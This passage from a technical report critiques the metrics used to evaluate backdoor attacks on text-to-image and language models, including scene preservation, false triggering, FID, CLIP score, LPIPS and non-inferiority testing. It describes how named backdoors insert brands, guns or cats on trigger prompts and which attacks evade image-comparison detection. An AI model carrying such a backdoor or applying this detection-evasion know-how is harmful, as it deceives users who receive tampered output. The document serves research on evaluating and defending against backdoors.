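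Averaging over $N$ images gives the rate for the attack:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{yes answers for image } i}{\text{questions for image } i}$$

The list of items limits what PSR can detect. The list has no entry for "holding", so the image scores the same whether the man holds the new animal or stands beside it. The man appears in the list twice, so an image without him loses two thirds of its score, while an image without the street loses one third. For "Three black dogs running on the beach", the list leaves out the dogs along with their number and colour, so "beach" is the only item and the image scores either 0 or 1. For "a photo of a dog", the list is empty, and the evaluator has to exclude the prompt.

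The list of questions also depends on the kind of target. A patch should not change the dogs, so the same prompt gives four questions, about a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. If the target is a black and white style, GPT-4o leaves out the question about colour and asks the other three. BadT2I's PSRs of 89.69% for patches and 82.19% for objects come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them means little.

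PSR has no meaning when the target is a fixed image, and Lin's team marks it as not applicable there. A perfect attack of that kind removes everything the user asked for, so any yes answer would be a coincidence. The same is largely true of TPA, whose PSR is only 5.5% because it replaces the user's whole prompt with "A photo of a cat".

A PSR is easier to interpret next to the score of a model without a backdoor, because such a model doesn't draw everything in the prompt either. The benchmark doesn't include that score, and the nearest substitute is clean accuracy, which GPT-4o computes in a similar way on prompts without the trigger. EvilEdit has a PSR of 85.25% and a clean accuracy of 83.01%, so it seems to preserve the scene about as well as the model draws scenes from clean prompts. The comparison is rough because the clean-prompt questions also cover the main object, including its number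 and colour. To estimate the low end of the scale, an evaluator could have the unattacked model draw "A photo of a cat" and ask the PSR questions about those images. TPA's PSR of 5.5% may be no higher than the score those images would get.

### BAGM's robustness measure

Vice and colleagues used a coarser measure. Their backdoors add a brand to an ordinary product, so that "burger" produces a McDonald's burger, "coffee" a Starbucks cup and "drink" a Coca-Cola. A clean copy of CLIP sorts each image into one of three classes: the ordinary product, the branded product, or anything else. Robustness is the share of images in the first two classes:

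$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{ordinary}} + N_{\text{branded}}}{N}$$

On Stable Diffusion, a version of the attack that retrains the text encoder had a success rate of 87.9% and a robustness of 94.9%. A simpler version, which only edits the tokenized prompt, had a success rate of 47.2% and a robustness of 87.3%. Because CLIP gives each image one label, robustness minus success rate is the share of images with an unbranded product, about 7% for the first version and 40% for the second (own arithmetic).

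Robustness can never be lower than the success rate. An attack that always produced a bare McDonald's logo would score 100% on robustness if CLIP put the logo in the branded class, even though the burger was missing. Vice and colleagues report that their attacks raised robustness on Stable Diffusion by 17% to 27%, which means the unattacked model scored only about 75% (own arithmetic). The attacks more likely raised the score by making the coffee or burger more prominent than by making the model more faithful to its prompts. Many of the prompts, which came from COCO captions, may mention a coffee or a burger as a detail of a larger scene. If the backdoor moves that detail to the foreground, CLIP recognises it more often, even as the rest of the scene shrinks.

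### How often both succeed in the same image

The success rate and PSR are separate averages, so they don't show how often a single image has both the cat and the requested scene. If an attack produces the cat in half of its images and preserves the scene in half, the share with both could be anywhere from zero to half. It can easily be close to zero, because images where the backdoor fails to fire keep the scene but lack the cat.

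Let $h_i$ be 1 if image $i$ shows the target and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r_i$ be the image's preservation score. A joint score for the attack is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i r_i$$

Let $a$ be the attack success rate and $p$ the PSR. The product $h_i r_i$ can't be larger than either factor, so $J$ can't exceed the smaller of $a$ and $p$. And since $(1-h_i)(1-r_i)$ is never negative, $h_i r_i$ is at least $h_i + r_i - 1$. Averaging over all images gives

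$$\max(0,\; a+p-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(a,\, p)$$

The table applies these bounds to the benchmark's object-replacement test, with GPT-4o as the judge. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Method | ASR | PSR | Lowest possible $J$ | Highest possible $J$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 96.80 | 5.50 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| TI | 88.70 | 30.34 | 19.0 | 30.3 |
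| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 46.4 | 61.1 |
| DB | 51.30 | 60.22 | 11.5 | 51.3 |
| BadT2I (object) | 40.30 | 82.19 | 22.5 | 40.3 |

EvilEdit's lowest possible score is above the highest possible scores of TPA, TI and BadT2I, so it beats all three at putting a cat into the requested scene. The bounds don't settle whether it also beats DB. They do give a minimum for how much of the scene survives when the attack works. In the worst case, where every image without the cat keeps its whole scene, EvilEdit's images with the cat keep 75.9% of theirs on average. For BadT2I the minimum is 55.8%, well below its PSR of 82.19% (own arithmetic).

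Lin's team could replace the ranges with exact values, because GPT-4o judges the target and the preserved content of each image in the same run. $J$ needs no chosen weight because it multiplies the two results for each image instead of trading one average against another. It gives partial credit, so a $J$ of 30% can mean that 30% of images were perfect or that 60% had the cat and half of the scene. A stricter count would include only images with the cat and every other item. The published averages don't give a useful lower limit on that count, because every image could be missing one item even when PSR is high.

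Yang and colleagues did count joint successes. Their attack, MultiAttack, adds an object such as a gun to the picture and is meant to keep the object that the user requested. Their visual stealth score is the share of images in which a detector finds both objects. They used two detectors: a ResNet-50 model trained on a large set of image categories, and OWL-ViT, which searches the image for objects named in words. BAGM's robustness, by contrast, also counts images that show only one of the two objects. The last column gives the range of joint rates that the two separate rates would allow (own arithmetic). The MultiAttack rows are for the version whose trigger is a homoglyph, a foreign letter that looks like a Latin one.

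| Attack and judge | Gun (%) | Requested object (%) | Both (%) | Possible range (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling, ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 70.6 | 69.9–73.8 |
| EvilEdit, ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 95.5 | 70.0 | 69.0–73.5 |
| MultiAttack, ResNet-50 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 82.6 | 81.2–86.6 |
| Rickrolling, OWL-ViT | 56.3 | 77.3 | 41.6 | 33.6–56.3 |
| EvilEdit, OWL-ViT | 56.0 | 76.6 | 41.3 | 32.6–56.0 |
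| MultiAttack, OWL-ViT | 75.6 | 72.1 | 54.2 | 47.7–72.1 |

With ResNet-50, the separate rates would have been enough to rank MultiAttack first, because its range lies entirely above the others. With OWL-ViT, the ranges overlap, so only the joint count determines the order.

Rickrolling keeps the requested object in 96.1% of images here, although its PSR in Lin's benchmark was 5.5%. The task was different because Yang's team set the target of both older attacks to a photo of the requested object and a gun, so the attacker's prompt included what the user wanted. They did this to make the comparison fair, but the results are for adapted versions of these attacks.

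The joint rate also covers less of the prompt than PSR does, because it checks for one requested object and ignores the setting and everything else. The name "visual stealth" overstates what the rate measures, since a user who asked for a cat is unlikely to overlook a gun beside it. With both judges, MultiAttack leads on this rate only because it produces more guns, and it keeps the requested object slightly less often than the older attacks do.

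### Prompts that set off the backdoor by accident

A backdoor can also fire when a prompt contains only part of the trigger or something similar to it. The attacker doesn't want this, because it exposes the backdoor to users who know nothing about the trigger. Few randomly chosen clean prompts come close to the trigger, so tests on them will usually miss this behavior. To detect it, an evaluator has to write prompts that nearly match the trigger.

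*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) did so for an attack named SemBD. SemBD's trigger is a meaning with four parts: a subject, an action, an object and a scene. In the main example, a cat chases a butterfly in a yard, and any wording of that event should activate the backdoor. The team planted the backdoor with 11 paraphrases and tested it on 100 new ones from GPT-5, all of which activated it in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

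They then removed or changed parts of the meaning and measured the false trigger rate, the share of these prompts that still activated the backdoor. They tested 100 prompts of each type. SDXL, the second model in the table, is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| What is wrong with the prompt | Example | v1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No subject | In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off | 7.0 | 37.8 |
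| No action | The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| No object | That kitty moved across the yard | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| No scene | A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Two parts missing | The cat is in the yard | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Three parts missing | A cat is sleeping on a sofa | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar event | A dog in the yard chased a butterfly | 6.2 | 8.0 |
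| Unrelated | The people at the beach are enjoying watching the kite | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack has the most trouble with prompts that are missing one part of the trigger. On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts without the cat still activate the backdoor. Even when none of 100 independent trials activates it, the true rate could still be about 3%. The full trigger is an ordinary sentence, so someone who innocently asks for a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard will also activate the backdoor. The false trigger rate doesn't count this case because the prompt contains the complete trigger.

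The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a backdoor also fires on prompts that resemble its trigger. To keep the trigger narrow, Chen and colleagues trained the model to treat fragments of the trigger sentence as the original model would, and they varied the strength of this training. Without it, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor 77.8% of the time on v1.5. The rate fell to 12.2% at a strength of 0.3 and to 3.0% at 0.5, the setting they chose. Attack success was 100% in all three cases, so an evaluation without near-miss prompts would have missed the difference.

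The overall false-activation rate depends on which near-miss prompts are included, and adding easy ones lowers it without changing the model. At the chosen setting it was 3.0% on v1.5 and 5.7% on SDXL, but the four types with a single missing part average 10.6% and 20.3% (own arithmetic). The rate also seems to vary between training runs. At strengths of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it was 2.1%, 3.0%, 7.3% and 1.2% on v1.5, which doesn't look like an effect of strength alone. Chen's team repeated the attack with six random seeds, but for those runs they reported attack success, clean-prompt fidelity and detection by defences, not false activation.

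Some false activation may be hard to avoid when the trigger is a meaning. The new paraphrases had CLIP similarities of 0.65 to 0.94 to the training sentences. On v1.5, the prompts with one part missing had average similarities of 0.66 to 0.76 to the full trigger, within that range. A simple similarity threshold low enough to include every paraphrase would therefore include many incomplete prompts. Similarity also poorly predicts which incomplete prompts activate the backdoor. On v1.5, prompts without the object and prompts with two parts missing both average 0.72, but only the first group ever activated it.

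Chen's team compared SemBD with six earlier attacks on several other metrics but reported a false trigger rate only for SemBD, so it is hard to tell whether 3.0% is high. Neither Lin's benchmark nor the five metrics that Vice's team proposed measure false activation. Only one of the four papers includes a near-miss test, but four papers are too few to estimate how often researchers omit it.

Yang's team instead checked how often people would type the trigger by chance. They found one of their triggers, the rare token "cf", in none of 10,000 COCO captions and concluded that ordinary users won't type it. But zero occurrences in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300 prompts a day on a service that handles a million a day (own arithmetic). Photo captions also differ from what people type into an image generator. CLIP's tokenizer ignores capitals, so a prompt asking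 for a "CF card", a kind of memory card, would contain the trigger.

Even if a trigger is rare, an evaluator should test how the model reacts to similar prompts. For "cf", the evaluator could try other rare tokens, and for a Cyrillic letter, other Cyrillic letters. If the trigger is the phrase "beautiful car", the useful tests are "car" alone, "beautiful house", "lovely car" and "a car on a beautiful road". The unattacked model should receive the same prompts as a baseline. This comparison matters most for a trigger like BAGM's "burger", which the attacker expects people to type without knowing what it does. A false activation would be a McDonald's logo on a sandwich or a hot dog, and the unattacked model may also draw a few of those.

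## Whether clean prompts are served as before

Papers on backdoors use "utility" and "fidelity" for several properties of the images a model generates from clean prompts. FID measures how closely the images resemble real ones. The clean CLIP score and clean accuracy (ACC) measure how well they match their prompts, and LPIPS measures how similar they are to the original model's images from the same starting noise.

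Attackers often train for sameness. Lin and colleagues describe attacks on diffusion models with one general formula, in which this term protects clean prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \sum_{y,\epsilon}\big\|\hat M(y,\epsilon)-M(y,\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the backdoored one, $y$ a clean prompt and $\epsilon$ the starting noise. The term is zero only if both models produce the same output. Chen and colleagues use a similar term in MELT, their attack on Stable Diffusion 3, to keep the text encoders' output for clean prompts unchanged. But they evaluate the backdoored model on clean prompts with FID and the clean CLIP score, neither of which measures whether the output is the same as the original model's.

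### How FID compares two sets of images

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images, usually photographs. A classifier named Inception-v3 converts each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, which describe what is in it. The evaluator computes the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, once for the reference set ($\mu_r$, $\Sigma_r$) and once for the generated set ($\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$). Then

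$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The squared distance between the means is large when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of some feature, for example because they are all slightly blurred. The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, measures how differently the two sets vary and is zero when the covariances are equal. For a single feature, it reduces to $(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the standard deviations.

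Suppose there are only two features and they are uncorrelated. In the reference set, their means are 5 and 3 and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. In the generated set, their means are 6 and 3 and their standard deviations are both 1. The means contribute $(5-6)^2+(3-3)^2=1$ to the FID. The standard deviations contribute $(2-1)^2+(1-1)^2=1$, because the generated images vary less in the first feature than the reference images do. The FID is therefore 2.

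Correlations between features also affect the FID. If both sets have the same means and all standard deviations are 1, but the features have a correlation of 0.5 in one set and −0.5 in the other, the FID is about 0.54. A model could produce this result by drawing the right number of beaches and dogs but rarely putting them in the same image.

An FID has no natural unit or passing score, and can only be compared with another FID computed with the same reference images, number of images and software. Chen's team measured 19.7 for the original Stable Diffusion v1.5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, measured 18.3 for the same model on COCO. Lin's benchmark has no FID for the original model, and four of the five attacks in its object-replacement test have FIDs between 17.67 and 19.25. All four attacks would appear to improve the images if the baseline were 19.7, but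 two would appear to make them worse if it were 18.3.

### What FID gets wrong

FID is biased upwards in small samples. If both sets come from the same source and contain $N$ images each, their sample means still differ by chance, and this alone adds an expected $2\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)/N$ to the score. Errors in the covariances add more. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so a model tested on 5,000 images will look worse than the same model tested on 50,000. Using equal numbers of images helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias also depends on the model. To correct for it, an evaluator can compute FID at several sample sizes, plot it against $1/N$ and extend the line to $1/N = 0$. Lin's and Chen's teams both used 10,000 images, a common choice.

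Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting photographs into a thousand ImageNet categories, which include many dog breeds but not human faces. FID can therefore fail to reflect damage to a face that any viewer would notice. How software shrinks images before passing them to Inception also affects the score. The clean-fid library, one of the tools Lin's team used, standardises this step.

The reference set matters as much. Among the attacks that produce a fixed image, Lin and colleagues list an FID of 13.50 for VillanDiffusion and 28.81 for VillanCond, its text-to-image version, and conclude that VillanCond sacrifices a lot of utility. But they tested VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and VillanCond on captioned photographs of celebrities. The two scores come from different base models and different reference sets, so the difference between them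 is weak evidence about the backdoors.

A model can also lower its FID by producing images that look more like the reference photographs, even if users would not prefer them. On SDXL, all eight attacked models in Chen's comparison had FIDs between 18.15 and 18.43, lower than the original's 18.65. The eight backdoors are unlikely to have all improved the model. The attacks may have shifted its style slightly towards COCO photographs, or the original's score may have been high by chance, which would have affected all eight comparisons.

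FID barely changes when failures are rare, but rare failures matter a great deal in a test for backdoors. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and ruining an image raises its value by 3. If every image is ruined, the mean shifts by 3 and the FID is 9. If one image in a hundred is ruined, the mean shifts by only 0.03, the standard deviation rises to about 1.044, and the FID is 0.0028. A hundredth of the failures thus produces about a three-thousandth of the score (own arithmetic). A model that answered one clean prompt in a hundred with the attacker's target could easily pass an FID test.

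Researchers have proposed several replacements. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but compares the similarities between individual images:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two images' features are, $x$ and $x'$ are reference images, and $y$ and $y'$ are generated images. This quantity has an unbiased estimate, so small samples don't inflate it on average. It also doesn't reduce each set of images to a mean and a covariance. CMMD applies the same idea to CLIP's features, which cover far more than ImageNet's categories. Other evaluators keep the Fréchet formula but replace Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels. Precision and recall metrics measure the images' quality and variety separately, while FID combines them into one number.

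Backdoor research has been slow to adopt these metrics. Lin's 2025 benchmark and the two 2026 papers by Chen's and Wang's teams all use FID, and none reports KID or CMMD. Wang's team adds an aesthetics score, in which a trained model predicts how attractive people would find an image. This score can also be better for a damaged model. One model with 50 backdoors scored 5.2, against 5.1 for the original, although people judged that 8.7% of the backdoored model's images didn't match their clean prompts.

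### Images that match their prompts

FID does not depend on the prompts, so pairing each of 10,000 images with another image's prompt would not change it.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much this can hide. Eight simulated attackers, all using the same method, planted backdoors one after another in the same copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each backdoor turned one concept into another, such as sunglasses into a sandwich. People then judged whether images generated from clean prompts showed what the prompts described. The table lists the original model and four attacked ones, tested on prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Nightshade is an attack that poisons training images, and Hydra is Wang's own method.

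| Model | Backdoors | FID | ACC (people, %) | ACC (CLIP threshold, %) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 18.70 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Hydra | 500 | 20.11 | 96.6 | 93.4 |
| Nightshade | 250 | 20.16 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 50 | 20.74 | 35.8 | 29.2 |
| Rickrolling | 50 | 21.43 | 91.3 | 90.1 |

The four attacked models have FIDs within 1.32 points of each other, but their human-rated accuracy ranges from 35.8% to 96.6%. Rickrolling has the worst FID of the four and the second-best accuracy. Nearly two thirds of VillanDiffusion's images failed to show what the prompt asked for, although the model looks only slightly damaged when judged by FID alone.

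These human figures are rough, because people judged 100 randomly sampled images for each model and only one person judged each image. But sampling error of up to ten points either way couldn't explain a gap of more than 60 points.

The clean CLIP score, the similarity between an image and its clean prompt, is the usual automatic measure of how well images match their prompts. It falls clearly when a model breaks down. BiBadDiff, the data-poisoning attack in Lin's benchmark, scored 13.87, while most of the other attacks scored between 25 and 28. According to GPT-4o, the BiBadDiff images contained only 19.48% of the requested content.

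CLIP is much worse at detecting subtler mistakes. It often ignores word order, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" get almost the same score for a picture of either scene. It also counts poorly and can miss a wrong colour on the right object. Its text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so the evaluation ignores anything a long prompt asks for after that.

Several newer metrics replace the single similarity score with questions about the image. TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions and a vision model to answer them from the image. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. GPT-4o computes Lin's ACC in a similar way, from yes/no questions about everything in the prompt.

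Questions about the generated images reveal errors in number and colour, and they can show which kind of content a backdoor damages. If a model's clean accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, the evaluator can check whether the model gets colours wrong everywhere or fails only on the dogs that the attack was meant to replace. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats is most likely to harm results on clean prompts about dogs, and averaging over all of COCO makes that harm look smaller. Evaluators should therefore report results for prompts about the target and the replaced object separately.

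Wang's team instead counts an image as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold, which they set at the 25th percentile of the similarities for clean generations. About 75% of the images used to set the threshold should therefore pass, yet the original model's accuracy is 94.4% to 95.9% on the three test sets. Either the threshold came from other images or the description is incomplete. The choice of threshold matters because its results sometimes differ widely from human judgments. For BAGM with 500 backdoors on COCO prompts, people accepted 77.2% of the images, but only 34.2% passed the CLIP threshold.

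### The same picture as before

To test for sameness, the evaluator gives the original and the backdoored model the same clean prompt and the same starting noise, then compares the two images with LPIPS. A pretrained image network processes both pictures. At each chosen layer $l$, the evaluator takes the network's normalised features $\phi_l$ at every position, weights them and sums the squared differences:

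$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\Big\| w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\Big\|^2$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from experiments in which people saw an image patch and two altered copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Identical images score 0.

The three meanings of fidelity come apart in Lin's object-replacement test.

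| Method | FID (lower is better) | Clean CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is more alike) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TI | 18.44 | 27.36 | 0.0055 |
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 19.25 | 27.02 | 0.1745 |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 27.32 | 0.1783 |
| BadT2I (object) | 17.95 | 27.30 | 0.2133 |
| DB | 38.25 | 24.37 | 0.5877 |

TI and TPA differ by only 0.81 in FID and 0.34 in clean CLIP score, but TPA's LPIPS is about 32 times TI's (own calculation). TI leaves the weights that process clean prompts unchanged, so these prompts produce almost the same pictures as before. TPA retrains the text encoder, which slightly shifts the encodings of clean prompts. Over dozens of denoising steps, the effect can grow until a prompt for a dog on a beach produces a different dog on a different beach. The new pictures are about as good as the old ones, so FID and the CLIP score barely change.

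EvilEdit and BadT2I have the two best FIDs, although both change clean images more than TI and TPA do. The rank correlation between FID and LPIPS across the five methods is only 0.2 (own calculation). DB is worst on all three metrics, which suggests that the metrics' rankings differ mainly when the damage is small.

A high LPIPS doesn't necessarily mean harm, because LPIPS also rises when the dog faces the other way. Interpreting a value such as 0.18 requires two more measurements. The first compares two runs of the original model with the same noise, on different hardware if users' hardware will differ, and gives the lowest value one can expect. The second compares two runs with different noise and gives the value for unrelated images of the same prompt. If the second value were about 0.6, DB would have changed clean images almost as much as a new seed does. Lin's benchmark includes neither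 measurement.

Whether a backdoored model produces the same images as the original matters most for detection. An auditor with the official model can run a few ordinary prompts through it and the suspect copy, then compare the images. A difference proves that someone changed the model, but an honest fine-tune would also change the images. TI would be much harder to detect this way than TPA, even though FID does not distinguish them.

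### How large a change each metric registers

Chen and colleagues list results for the original Stable Diffusion 3 beside those for the attacked versions, and the comparison shows what FID and the clean CLIP score can detect. They test seven combinations of text encoders with four kinds of target, for 28 settings in total, and average each result over three to five specific targets. The original model has an FID of 24.46 and a clean CLIP score of 15.03.

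FID is above the original's value in 27 of the 28 settings, with an average of 25.05 (own arithmetic). All 28 comparisons use the same baseline, so if it were low by chance, nearly every attack would appear harmful. Comparisons between attacked models don't depend on the baseline. For each of the four kinds of target, every setting that altered T5-XXL, the largest encoder, has a higher FID than every setting that left it unchanged. The two groups average 25.31 and 24.72 (own arithmetic). With 10,000 images, FID seems able to detect a change of about half a point when it recurs across many models.

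A single difference of that size is less informative. For the style attack on the two smaller encoders, the paper lists an FID of 24.35 in one place and 24.72 in another. One may be a typo. If both are measurements of the same setting, FID can differ by 0.37 even when the attack is the same.

The clean CLIP score shows no such pattern. It is higher than the original model's in 16 of the 28 settings and lower in 12, about the split expected by chance. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.34 around their mean (own arithmetic), so a single result within about 0.7 of the baseline can't be distinguished from chance variation. Chen's team used only 50 captions for this metric, compared with 10,000 for FID. Lin's team used 1,000 prompts for the equivalent score.

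The scores are also strangely low. A clean CLIP score of 15 is close to the 13.87 of BiBadDiff, which had largely stopped following prompts. Yet Chen's figure belongs to an untouched model, and the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 also gets only 15.20. A different scale doesn't explain this, because the same paper reports scores of up to 30.61 for images compared with target prompts. If the evaluation had paired images with the wrong captions, the scores would be this low, and they would remain stable however much an attack damaged prompt matching. Whatever the cause, the scores only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the attacks leave utility unaffected.

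### BAGM's change in utility

The BAGM attacks, which add brands to burgers and drinks, come with their own measure. CLIP gives each image from a clean prompt a probability $P(i)$ of matching that prompt, and utility $U$ is the average of these probabilities. The measure is the absolute difference between the original and the backdoored model:

$$|\Delta U| = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_{\text{original}}(i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_{\text{backdoored}}(i)\right|$$

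On Stable Diffusion, $|\Delta U|$ was 0.0204 for the attack on the text encoder and 0.0069 for the attack on the denoising network. The largest value on any model was 0.0409.

The absolute value does not show whether the backdoored model follows clean prompts better or worse. A ranking by $|\Delta U|$ would penalise a change of 0.02 equally in either direction, so assessing damage requires the sign of $\Delta U$.

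Averaging before subtracting hides more. If the probability rises by 0.20 for half of the prompts and falls by 0.20 for the other half, $|\Delta U|$ is zero, even though every prompt has changed. Reversing the order prevents this:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|P_{\text{original}}(i)-P_{\text{backdoored}}(i)\big|$$

$D$ is never smaller than $|\Delta U|$, and in the example it is 0.20. Some of $D$ will be ordinary variation between images, so the evaluator should use the same noise for both models. The evaluator could also report the share of prompts that lost more than, say, 0.30, because the average can be small even when a few prompts fail completely.

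### What the training would have changed anyway

Any fine-tuning changes a model, even without a backdoor. If an attacker trains on a few thousand images and the FID rises by two points, the cause may be the trigger, the choice of images, a high learning rate or too many steps. To isolate the trigger's effect, the evaluator needs a control model trained with the same number of examples, steps and settings, but with each poisoned example replaced by its clean version.

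Let $F$ be the FID of each model. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$F_{\text{backdoored}}-F_{\text{original}} = \underbrace{(F_{\text{backdoored}}-F_{\text{control}})}_{\text{due to the backdoor}}+\underbrace{(F_{\text{control}}-F_{\text{original}})}_{\text{due to the training}}$$

If the original model has an FID of 19.0, the control 21.0 and the backdoored model 21.4, the backdoor accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.4-point increase. Training runs differ by chance, so a 0.4-point difference means little unless it recurs across several controls and several backdoored models.

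BiBadDiff mislabels part of a training set and otherwise uses ordinary training. In Lin's benchmark, the attacked model had an FID of 105.20. The mislabelled pictures could have caused this collapse in quality, but so could the training itself, if its data were too narrow or its captions too simple for the realistic prompts in the test. A control trained on the same pictures with correct labels would show whether the mislabelling was responsible.

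DB needs a control for the same reason. It trains the denoising network on six pictures, which can harm a model even when the pictures are correctly labelled. Chen's team tested a personalisation attack that also appears to train the whole denoising network, some 860 million parameters. The attacked model's FID was 18.78, slightly better than the original model's 19.7. DB's FID of 38.25 in Lin's benchmark may therefore come more from the training settings than from the backdoor.

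Some attacks don't need a separate control. MELT's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where the utility term compares the encoder in training with a frozen copy of the original. At the start the two are identical, so the utility term is already at its minimum. Without the backdoor term there is nothing to correct and training leaves the encoder as it was. The control is then the original model itself, and any change beyond chance is due to the backdoor. The same holds for TPA, whose method MELT adapts, and for EvilEdit, which does no training at all.

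The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing the backdoored model with the trigger-free control shows how much the backdoor itself degrades output on clean prompts. A user who downloads the tampered copy also gets the effects of the training, so the original model is the right baseline for what that user will experience. Evaluations of defences use a never-poisoned model as their control for much the same reason.

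### Showing that nothing important changed

Authors often report that a backdoored model's scores don't differ significantly from the original's, and conclude that the attack preserved fidelity. But a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose 84 of 100 images from the original model match their prompts, and 78 of 100 from the backdoored model do. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 5, so the result isn't statistically significant but is still compatible with severe damage. Testing fewer images makes a significant result less likely, so authors could fail to find a difference just by using a small sample.

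To show preservation, the evaluator must decide beforehand on the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, $\delta$. If $d$ is the backdoored model's score minus the original's, the evaluator may claim that nothing important was lost only if the lower end of the confidence interval for $d$ is above $-\delta$. Medical researchers use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper drug works nearly as well as an established one. An equivalence test also requires the upper end to be below $+\delta$. It suits the claim that a model behaves as before, because a large improvement is also a change.

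A test like this rightly places the burden of proof on the claim that performance on clean prompts is preserved. If the sample is small, the interval is wide and the test does not support the claim. For a margin of 2 points and an accuracy of about 84%, the evaluator needs about 4,200 images from each model to have an 80% chance of showing preservation when nothing has changed (calculated for this report, with a one-sided 5% error rate).

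Using the same prompts and noise for both models greatly reduces the number of images needed, because only pairs where one model passes and the other fails contribute to the uncertainty. If this happens on 5% of the prompts, about 770 pairs are enough (own arithmetic). The reduction is largest for attacks like TI that leave clean images almost unchanged.

The margin must not depend on the results. In Chen's tests, the attacks that replace the whole prompt and alter T5-XXL raised FID by 1.15 to 1.58 points. An author could choose a margin of 2 and try to claim that these attacks preserved image quality, but a margin of 1 would support the opposite conclusion. The paper calls the increases slight and doesn't state a margin. One defensible margin would be the smallest FID difference at which people in a blind comparison can tell which of two image sets is worse.

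Image quality, prompt match and sameness each need their own margin. A model that passes on FID has shown nothing about the other two.

### General benchmarks for text models

Evaluations of backdoored language models have the same gaps. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model write favourably or unfavourably about a topic. They measured utility with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, because potential victims may check a model's score on a standard benchmark before choosing it, and a low score would put them off. They left particular abilities, such as coding and writing fiction, to future work.

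MMLU fits that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how well the model serves its users, because it tests which of four answers the model picks and not how the model writes. One variant of the attacks trains the model to give an ordinary answer and then add the biased one. If the model also did this on clean prompts, users would get oddly long, two-part replies, but the MMLU score might not change. An unchanged score can also hide changes in individual answers, as $|\Delta U|$ can for images. For example, a model that loses 300 correct answers and gains 300 others keeps the same score.

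Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, grade written replies instead. Their attack uses a language model to produce poisoned training data, for example to make a chatbot recommend McDonald's when a prompt mentions "fast food". To measure clean utility, they have GPT-4 grade the model's replies to the opening questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and they report the average. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations on writing, reasoning, coding and other subjects. The measure leaves out MT-Bench's follow-up questions, so it can't detect a model that loses track of a conversation.

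AutoBackdoor has the highest clean utility in all 24 comparisons with four older attacks, usually about 7.1 compared with 6.7 to 7.0 for the others. But the tables have no row for the unattacked model, so they don't show whether any of the attacks preserved utility. All the models were also trained on 1,000 ordinary examples from the public Alpaca dataset, and that training alone may have lowered or raised their utility. The right control would be a model trained only on those 1,000 examples.

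Such a control might also explain a puzzling result. With ten poisoned examples, AutoBackdoor scored 7.10 on Llama 3.1, while the older attacks scored between 6.71 and 6.99. With 200, it scored 7.18. Ten examples among a thousand should hardly affect answers about algebra or travel, so all the attacks should score about the same with ten. AutoBackdoor's advantage may come from a difference in training or grading that has little to do with the backdoor.

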